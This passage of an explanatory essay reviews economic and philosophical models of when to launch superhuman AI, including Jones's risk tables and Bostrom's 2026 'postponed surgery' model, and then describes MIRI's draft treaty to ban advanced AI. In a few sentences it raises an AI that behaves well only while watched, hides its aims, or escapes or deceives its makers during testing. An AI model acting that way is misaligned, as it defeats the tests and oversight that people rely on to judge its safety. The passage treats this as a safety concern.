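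With *γ* at 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With *γ* at 2, people reach 1.57 times today's consumption within five years, and their utility is then too close to its upper limit for further gains to justify more risk.

Jones favours values above 1. At 1 or below, a planner offered infinite wealth would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. Values above 1 put a ceiling on how good wealth can make a life, but that ceiling may not be fixed. In 1800 nobody could buy an anaesthetic at any price, so the best life money could buy was worse than it is now. If AI invented goods of similar importance, it would raise the ceiling, and the planner should accept more risk than the lower rows of the table allow.

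### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once whether to adopt AI for good or never adopt it. AI now carries a one-time risk of failure, *p*, at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest *p* the planner should accept in the 2023 version.

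| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2, infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7%. A year of life for the average American is already worth 6 points out of a possible 7, so unlimited money could add only one more. Ordinary growth would eventually close most of that gap anyway, which is worth about half a point after discounting. The AI therefore adds about half a point out of 7, or 7%.

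Longer lives count for much more because each added year adds 6 or 7 points, however rich people already are. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones's planner also discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the risk of dying, so a person's future is worth about 50 years of present welfare at the old death rate and 67 at the new one. Since 50 is a quarter less than 67, the planner should accept a 25% chance of immediate death even if the AI made no one richer. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units".

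The risk of dying and the risk of extinction are equivalent for each person but not for humanity. If a tenth of a village dies every year, the survivors can raise children, and the village may last for centuries. If there is a 10% chance each year that the whole village dies together, each villager faces the same danger, but nobody would be left to start again. Jones concedes that his planner treats these cases alike and that many people would not, which could lower the risk they accept. Growiec and Prettner (2025), who model extinction risk as a reason for impatience, support this distinction. They find that people can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children, but that extinction risk remains.

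If AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls and future generations get more weight, which agrees with Bostrom. If AI halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk above 90%, even with *γ* at 3, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed and fewer deaths then make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. These results also assume that people who refuse the AI never get longer lives from ordinary medicine or a safer AI. If they could get them 30 years later, the gamble would only bring longer lives 30 years sooner.

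### Waiting instead of refusing

A limit of 29% means that launching at any lower risk is better than never launching. But Jones notes that it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall, and that calculations like his apply once it can fall no further.

Suppose we add a one-year wait to Jones's second model. Let *γ* be 2, and assume that AI brings 10% growth and halves deaths, and that a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The planner should prefer launching today to never launching. But launching next year is better than either if the wait cuts the risk by more than about a third of a percentage point, to below about 19.7%.

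Forgone income alone is an even weaker reason to hurry. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, and the faster growth starts a year late. Thirty years from now, people would each consume about $742,000 a year instead of $803,000. The gap of over $60,000 is more than most people now earn, but it means little to someone consuming $742,000. Most of the welfare loss comes in the early years, when people are still fairly poor. If the launch would succeed and not lengthen lives, waiting a year loses about 0.2% of all future welfare with *γ* at 2, and about 0.7% with *γ* at 1. Both are millions of times Bostrom's figure for *k*, mainly because of discounting.

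Tom Houlden extended the first model in a 2024 post also called *The AI Dilemma*. He lets consumption grow by 2% a year even when the AI is off. With *γ* near 1, a 1% yearly risk of extinction and AI growth of 10%, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, because the planner no longer has to choose between AI and stagnation. In another case, the planner's best choice is never to run the AI.

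Houlden then lets the planner pause for six months. AI growth is 30% a year, and the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause lowers future welfare by around 0.4%. It raises welfare, by up to 3.27%, only when *γ* is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. So a short pause can gain much more than it loses, but whether it gains anything depends on *γ* and the discount rate, which people can't simply look up.

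Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause. If the yearly risk falls by 10% for each year of waiting (a safety progress, *r*, of 10%), five years bring it from 1% to 0.6%, and thirteen years to 0.27%. The original results recommended pauses only when safety improved quickly and either *γ* or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he added a note that an error had made his code stop at a pause length that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones, without checking for better ones further away. The corrected code recommends pauses that the published table missed, so the original post is poor evidence against waiting.

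### Whether growth itself makes people safer

In Jones's first model, switching off the AI ends the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose economic model Thorstad doubted, and the economist Philip Trammell think this makes stopping growth look too safe, because a society that stops growing still faces the background risk from technologies it already has.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give two reasons why faster growth might lower the total risk. First, a faster-growing society spends less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving it if it lasts 50 years and a 78% chance if it lasts 25. Second, richer people will give up more consumption for safety, for the same reason that *L* rises in Jones's model. Risk may then follow a Kuznets curve, rising and later falling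 as incomes grow, as many economists think air pollution does.

The first reason works only if the danger comes from time spent at a stage, so that moving faster shortens the exposure. Most of the risk from a superhuman AI seems to come from the launch itself, so launching sooner would not reduce it. Going slower would also leave time to look for dangers before the launch. The argument is also about speeding up all technology together. But speeding up AI while safety research continues at its old pace could easily raise the total risk.

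Aschenbrenner conceded in his original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that people may be unable to avert catastrophe however fast the economy grows, if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, raised a different objection in an online discussion of the paper. Governments build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and a rich country may fear it as much as a poor one. Wealth would then do little for safety unless rivals also learned to trust each other. Companies racing to build AI are in a similar position, since getting rich does not stop a firm from fearing its competitors.

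Trammell and Aschenbrenner restated the argument in December 2025. They find that when a risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, and that below this rate people don't have to trade consumption against survival. This is a good reason to oppose stagnation in general, but it doesn't show that AI development is too slow now. A person could accept the whole argument and still want faster growth in medicine and clean energy but a slower launch of superhuman AI.

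### How much to spend on safety

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the arrival of AI for granted. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's national income in response to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worthwhile. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average annual income of about $85,000.

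In his baseline, Jones assumes that the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1% and that unlimited spending could remove half of it. Spending one year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of its income on safety each year of the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth only $5 million, the recommended spending falls to 8.3% of income.

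Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The calculation counts only people now alive. Giving some weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

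Jones does not compare spending with delay, but his numbers allow a rough comparison. On the welfare scale of his first paper, with *γ* at 2, giving up 15.8% of consumption for ten years loses nearly three times as much welfare as starting AI-driven growth a year late. A year's delay that removed the same third of a percentage point of risk would therefore lose less welfare than the spending, so long as the people waiting did not also miss out on cures. When Gilson (2026) reported on the estimate in January, Jones still declined to name an exact figure.

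### Successors, digital minds and the ceiling on welfare

In these models, only what happens to human beings counts, so extinction scores zero whatever comes after it. A successor that filled the galaxies with happy minds would score the same as one that filled them with unconscious factories, so the models rest on an assumed answer to Barnett's question about replacement. If the successor's future were worth half as much as ours, a 2% risk of extinction would count as a 1% risk, and the planner who should otherwise never switch the AI on would have reason to do so.

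The models can also overrate a launch. Suppose people hand control to a successor that keeps every human rich and healthy for centuries but uses the rest of the universe for something worthless. Jones's planner would count this as a complete success, because consumption rose and humanity survived. Future generations in the models are people who are born, consume and die as we do, and the welfare function leaves out the value of settling other galaxies well.

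Houlden considers an AI that also makes the population grow, perhaps by creating digital minds, and finds that on the total view, population growth directly offsets extinction risk. If the number of minds grew by 2% a year and the annual risk of extinction were 1%, the planner would never switch the AI off. After a thousand years the chance that anyone was still alive would be about one in 20,000, yet the expected total would still be rising. Someone who accepts this rule will run the AI until it kills everyone. This is Wilkinson's problem of fanaticism again, except that the almost certain result is extinction rather than a wasted donation.

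## Bostrom's 2026 model of delay as postponed surgery

In Jones's second model, longer lives justified far more risk than higher incomes did. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing leaves out income and focuses on longer lives. He asks when people now alive should want developers to launch superhuman AI, if success would let them live for centuries. In 2003 he had told utilitarians to put safety far ahead of speed, but here he finds that a launch within months or a few years would often be best for people now alive, even at a high risk of death.

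### The patient who is already ill

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to launch superhuman AI to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient may live for several more months, with a slowly rising chance of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation could kill him at once, but if it works he gains many healthy years. He can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, though he may die before one arrives. Critics of AI developers often compare the launch to Russian roulette instead, which Bostrom thinks is wrong because someone who puts down the revolver is safe.

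The disease in this analogy is everything that already kills people. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superhuman AI that shares our aims to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

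The analogy fits individuals better than it fits humanity. The patient dies without surgery, but humanity replaces its dead and might last for a very long time without superhuman AI. The comparison works only if we count just the people who already exist. Bostrom deliberately adopts this person-affecting view and leaves the total view to later work, which he says he may never do. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the moral status of digital minds, so his calculations don't depend on whether an AI successor would have a life worth living. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a better theory and is therefore worth working out separately.

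### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age in the world from life expectancy at birth. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, and someone who faced it for ever would live for about 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises average life expectancy when:

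(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends mainly on how much life success would add. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%. If each of those years were also twice as good as a year now, it would be 67%.

Some readers took the 97% to be the risk that Bostrom finds acceptable. He replied that saying so would risk being highly misleading, because the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and it ignores much else that matters. A man of 40 who accepted a 90% chance of immediate death in return for a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years would raise his remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 140. Very few people would accept, and we would not call those who refused irrational.

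### How long to wait

Most people who fear a launch would like to postpone it until it is safer. To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by the same proportion every year. His formula for the best waiting time in years, *t*∗, is:

*t*∗ = (1/*r*) × ln( *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) )

- *p*₀ is the failure risk of a launch today, which in this paper means the chance that it kills everyone.
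- *r* is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

The symbol ln means the natural logarithm, and a result of zero or less means that people should launch at once.

Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting a year lowers it by about two percentage points. But one person in forty dies during that year and loses an 80% chance of a very long life, an average loss of two points per person. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best wait is about eight months.

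If the risk today is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by about five points, while deaths during that year reduce the average person's chance of benefiting by only about 1.25 points. Waiting is therefore better in the model, and the formula gives a best delay of 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and about a fifth of the people now alive have died. Average life expectancy is still about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

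The launch in the 20% example also takes place at a risk of about 19%. The starting risk determines how long people wait, but not the level of risk at which another year of waiting stops being worthwhile. One reader worried that people who repeated the calculation a year later would get the same answer and wait again, so the launch would never come. The basic formula avoids this problem because people stop waiting once the risk falls to a set level, and repeating the calculation doesn't change that level.

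The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 58 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
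| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk but loses the equivalent of 1.25 points, so people should launch immediately. If the risk falls by 90% a year, they should wait until it is about 1%, which takes only 20 months. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates, when researchers make steady progress but need many years to finish.

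However, the 2.5% annual death rate in Bostrom's formula is too high for a short wait. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, a rate of about 0.76%. Even if people have 40 years left on average, fewer than a fortieth of them die each year, because most deaths come at the end of a long life. With 0.76% in the formula, the best wait in the 20% example rises from eight months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the case for waiting only a few months depends largely on the 2.5% rate.

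### Discounting, better lives and fear of gambles

Bostrom then adds features to the model. Each row of the table includes one more feature than the row above it, and the risk falls by 10% a year in every row.

| Assumptions | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years |
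| People dislike gambling with their lifespan | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the best wait because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away. Someone who cares less about the year 2800 than about next year has less to gain from a launch, but a failed one would still kill her soon. The effect is much larger when safety improves slowly. At a risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

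Making life after the launch twice as good shortens the optimal wait, since people are then postponing better years, but this effect has a limit. With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, even an infinitely good life after the launch would justify launching at once only if the risk were below about 34%. People who wait a year keep most of their chance of reaching that life, so making it better also raises the value of a safer launch. The model therefore avoids the worst of the fanaticism that troubles Bostrom's 2003 argument, at least where waiting makes the launch safer.

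The last row allows for people who value a tenth extra century less than a first. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this with a curvature of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value years of life. Jones's *γ* applies to consumption, so the two numbers aren't comparable. At 0.26, people wait longer than in the row above, but they still launch at a risk of 18% in the first example and 21% in the second. Critics doubt that any curve fitted to choices about ordinary medical treatment describes how people feel about gambling with everyone's life at once.

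### Why a pause at the end is worth most

The model so far assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after the first superhuman system exists, while its makers are still holding it back. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess how the real one will behave. Once it exists, they can examine it in confinement, see how it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects progress to slow after the easiest problems are solved.

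In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% after that. The risk is about 30% lower after 3.6 months and nearly half gone after 1.3 years. If it was 20% when the system appeared, developers should pause for those 1.3 years, which lowers it to about 10%, and then launch. At a starting risk of 5% they should pause for 3.6 months, and at 80% for 6.3 years.

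Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People should move quickly towards a system that could take over, then pause before releasing it. Suppose that such a system is five years away, that research in the meantime cuts the risk by only 5% a year, and that a planner can shorten the five years at will. If the risk today is 20%, Bostrom calculates that she should build the system now and pause for 1.3 years, because the weak early research would not make up for the deaths and postponed benefits. If the risk is 80%, she should launch 2.2 years after the system would have appeared.

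Nobody has studied such a system, so the burst of early progress is a guess, though a reasonable one, since engineers learn more from a prototype aircraft in the hangar than from drawings of it. Bostrom's model puts all of the danger at launch, but he concedes that there may be no single launch, only a gradual process of development and release. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system might be able to escape or deceive its makers while they study it, and in that case building it quickly would itself be dangerous.

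*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that faces dangers during development as well as at its end. An extra month of research makes the later stages safer but prolongs the exposure to danger while the research is under way. Developing further before pausing can make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, but it leaves the developer unprotected from the dangers that come before the pause. A developer that pauses may also not return to its old path, because it will have more computing power when it resumes. The best time for a pause therefore depends on how the danger is spread over development, which Bostrom's scenarios don't establish.

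Bostrom also warns that attempts to bring about a pause could backfire, for instance by moving AI work to less careful countries.

### When death rates change, and when tests give warning

A cure for ageing that didn't need superhuman AI would greatly weaken the reason for haste. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly launch 50 years from now, since most of them would still be alive. In his scenario above, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fell to the level he expects after a successful launch. At a lower discount rate of 1.5%, it would be nearly 15 years. If new weapons or wars doubled the death rate, a developer facing a 20% risk should pause for under seven months instead of 1.3 years.

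Bostrom thinks deaths are more likely to rise than fall around the time such a system appears, because new medicines need long trials before they reach many people. But he doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is over the next few decades. Several readers objected that this probability is as important as the rate of safety progress, which he models in great detail. They are right that it matters, because only the additional deaths caused by a delay count against delaying.

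He then lets developers test the system as they work on it. At first they know only that its risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and they run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing a test. Developers can launch early after several passes in a row or hold back after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to just over five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a variant where the middle years of research go better, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. In both cases, people gain around 3% on average.

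Such tests would miss a system that behaved well only while its makers were watching. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superhuman AI may hide its aims and abilities. If so, a run of passes would prove much less than Bostrom's model assumes. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans because of them.

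### Giving priority to the worst off

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally do best with an earlier launch date than people who are comfortable. An eighty-year-old with heart failure may have two years to live and should want an early launch, while a healthy student has much more to lose and can wait. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. On that view, the interests of the sick and the old should count for more, which brings the best date forward.

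People in poor countries have less time left on average, because their lower life expectancy outweighs their youth, and Bostrom takes this as a further reason for an earlier launch. He also considers the view that a life is full by about 70, so that dying at 30 is a tragedy and dying at 90 is not. On this view the best wait would be significantly longer, because the young could lose their chance of a full life and the old would have little to gain. He rejects the view, arguing that old age seems worth less because it so often brings pain and loneliness, which AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

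Bostrom measures how badly off people are by how they would fare without AI. But a failed launch would kill about two billion children, whose lives would be shorter than those of almost anyone who dies of old age during a wait. Someone who gives priority to the people who end up with the least should therefore also worry more about a failed launch. Whether this outweighs the claims of the old depends on how much extra weight a short life gets, and Bostrom does not work out that case.

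### Whether extinction is more than everyone's death

In the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 20% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Building on this, one reader imagined somebody who could give 3% of people another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Judged by life expectancy alone, this is as good as a launch with a 97% risk of extinction, yet almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the killing to the launch, since the survivors could have children and rebuild.

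Bostrom replied that the 97% was never a recommendation and that his later models take more into account. He also said that killing people by lottery might be worse than letting technology advance, even if the results were the same. His first reply is fair, but the reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people following the basic formula would launch while it is still 32%. His second reply is weaker, because launching a superhuman AI is an act, and if it fails, the people who launched it kill everyone without meaning to.

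This reader's example shows how much the result depends on ignoring later generations. Even a little concern for them makes the launch much safer in the model. Another reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, this lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. In the 50% example, the wait roughly doubles to 20 years, and the risk again falls to about 6%.

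The same calculations support a delay longer than an early launch would allow but much shorter than generations. In an online debate, one participant argued that even people who count only those now alive should probably accept a delay of about ten years before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability. Meanwhile, developers could use closely controlled systems, no more capable than the best human experts, to find cures and reduce deaths. In the 20% example, a ten-year delay would lower life expectancy by only about 9%, from 1,121 years to 1,023, and would cut the risk from 20% to 7%. The participant doubted that this view could justify the much longer pauses that some safety campaigners want, and he put the chance that the world would make even the effort this view calls for at around 7%.

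Someone else in that debate objected to the rule that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers extinction risk by at least one percentage point. A society that accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year in return for faster progress would probably go extinct within a century. That is true only if people face the choice every year. A successful launch happens once, and people who had gained very long lives would have much less reason to keep risking them.

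### What people want besides a longer life

Many of the paper's critics complained that it counts only the length and quality of people's lives. People also want their children to thrive and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom does consider love for other people. An old woman may accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, but the grandson may want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He concedes that the wish for humanity to continue would need separate treatment.

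People disagree about how strong that wish is. Bostrom and others point out that governments spend far more on people now alive than on the distant future, and often leave debts to later generations. Defenders of the wish cite the care governments take to store nuclear waste safely for centuries. Both observations are true, but neither settles the matter. For example, someone may spend almost nothing on people who will live in 2500 and still be horrified to learn that there will be none.

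Häggström imagines asking ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that most would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. He has no survey to support this, but it seems plausible. He notes that one could overrule these people by claiming that they are confused about what they want, but he objects to paternalism that would expose everyone to a 95% risk of death.

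Bostrom's 95% figure comes from the basic model when waiting brings no gain in safety, so the only alternative to launching is never to launch. When he discounts the future by 3% a year, the model's result for that case becomes "never." Häggström's complaint about what most people want does not depend on this extreme example, though, since they might also refuse a 19% risk.

### Consent, and what readers will do with the numbers

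A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but in Bostrom's analogy a few developers or officials would operate on everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, which he thinks shows an elitist attitude. He wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch, but he doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either, but a majority vote would count their wishes too.

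More critics fear how people will use Bostrom's calculations than dispute them. Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the paper's restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause". If someone attacks the paper as reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one ethical view implies, while other readers come away believing that speed is wise. Häggström finds the idea of policymakers reading the paper nightmarish, and he worries that it will encourage Amodei to press ahead.

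A paper's summary often reaches people who never see its caveats. In February 2026 an economics blog reposted Bostrom's abstract. The abstract mentions the person-affecting view and the advice to move quickly and then pause briefly, but it leaves out the sentence about policy. A reader who doesn't know what "person-affecting" means could easily think the advice takes everything that matters into account.

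Bostrom answered that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. He noted that nobody had to accept his 2003 paper as policy either, although it took a view even further from how governments decide. This is a good defence of having written the 2026 paper, but a poorer one of stating its conclusions without saying that they depend on the view it assumes. The claim that superhuman AI is like surgery for a fatal illness is true of people now alive but may be false of humanity.

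### A worthless successor that spares people now alive

Bostrom's model counts only death as failure, so it would not count a successor with worthless aims as a failure if it let people live. In his conclusion, Bostrom says that the highest tolerable chance of a misaligned superhuman AI could plausibly be 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. For example, if every launch produced a misaligned AI, and half of these AIs killed all humans while the rest gave people long and healthy lives, the risk of death would be 50%. That is well below the 97% threshold, so launching would raise life expectancy even though misalignment was certain.

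How long people should wait depends on whether a failed successor would kill them, and if not, whether it would share its medicine. In the example with a 20% risk, the best wait is eight months if failure kills everyone. If the failed successor spares people but leaves them to die at the usual age, they lose their chance of 1,400 years of life, and the best wait is about five months. If it spares and cures them, they lose nothing included in the model and should launch at once.

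Suppose a launch today has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 15% chance of producing a successor that keeps every living person healthy for centuries but fills the galaxies with things of no value. In Bostrom's basic model, with safety progress of 10% a year, there is no reason to delay the launch. On the total view, the same launch has a 20% chance of losing nearly everything of value, so it would be worth postponing for a very long time.

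Someone who holds the person-affecting view can still dislike this result, because on many accounts of well-being, how well the lives of people now alive go depends partly on whether they get what they want. If a woman would give up a tenth of her expected lifespan to avoid handing the future to something worthless, she has a reason to wait that Bostrom's formula leaves out. In the examples above, a sacrifice of that size allowed for a decade or more of delay.

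## The proposed worldwide ban and the power needed to enforce it

Bostrom's calculations assume that somebody can set the launch date, but at present nobody can. Several companies in at least two countries are building ever more capable AI, and if one waits, another may go ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, want governments to stop all these companies at once. As Bostrom describes it, the proposal in their 2025 book is a treaty of unlimited duration under which nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms.

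Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares appear to favour building superhuman AI after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help people through the transition. Their ban is therefore a delay, though it might outlast everyone now alive.

After members of Congress asked what laws would help, MIRI drafted a treaty. The version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes with a warning that its authors are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a fuller draft in November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI followed it with a plain-language *Summary* in May 2026, and in July Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version of the 2025 draft under the same title. They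 still thought the plan would work if governments adopted it at once, and still saw no political will to do so.

### What the ban would cover

The draft prohibits countries from developing superintelligence, which it defines as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so Scher and colleagues limit the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

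| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them on a large scale. Doctors and drug companies would keep the AI they have and could develop more for particular tasks. This weakens Andreessen's charge against a ban, though patients would still miss any cure that only a more general system could find.

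Limits on computation would not work for long if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a task that now needs sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would run on an ordinary home computer in about four years. Inspectors would then have to watch people's homes, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

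They therefore want to restrict research as well, though they admit this is normally a bad idea and say they are not excited by it. The restrictions would include research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching any research the agreement prohibits outright. Work on AI for a single application, such as climate modelling or drug discovery, would stay legal.

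### Watching chips and watching researchers

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that TSMC relies on. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory onwards.

Owners of existing chips would have 120 days to move any group of them more powerful than sixteen H100s into a declared building. Sixteen H100s sold for about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A cluster that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit in the table and two years to reach the upper one, so a small secret cluster could do little. MIRI notes that sixteen is twice the number Yudkowsky and Soares describe as clearly safe in their book.

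Inspectors would monitor the declared buildings with cameras, power readings and records of what the chips were doing. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Finding all the chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate any centre with 10,000 or more H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. To compensate, they would offer asylum to people who report violations and let inspectors visit suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice.

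The research ban would also require inspectors to monitor people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on banned topics, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Major AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, and tens of millions of people know the basics of AI. The more of these people inspectors monitored, the more intrusive the ban would be. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on an entirely different approach to AI would be hard to detect.

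### Who would be in charge

The treaty on the book's website would create a world agency with a 15-member council that would decide most questions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and other countries would be elected to the remaining ten. In the November draft, the council would start with only the United States and China and would act only when both agreed, though it could add members later. Any other country could join the agreement, but the council could amend it without that country's consent.

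Giving control to two governments makes quick decisions easier and fits the present balance of power in AI. It also lets each government block scrutiny of itself. A surprise inspection needs the council's consent, so the United States could veto an inspection of an American site. To make up for this, the proposal relies on each country's spies to check on the other.

Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would have to explain each attack publicly, stop once the danger had passed, and not use it to change a government or take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack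 afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, either power could apparently block a finding against itself. David Abecassis, one of the authors, compares the arrangement to defensive military coalitions that former enemies formed against a common threat.

Proponents of the ban argue that it must be global because partial bans would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, one of those countries would probably catch up in a couple of years.

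### How the ban could end

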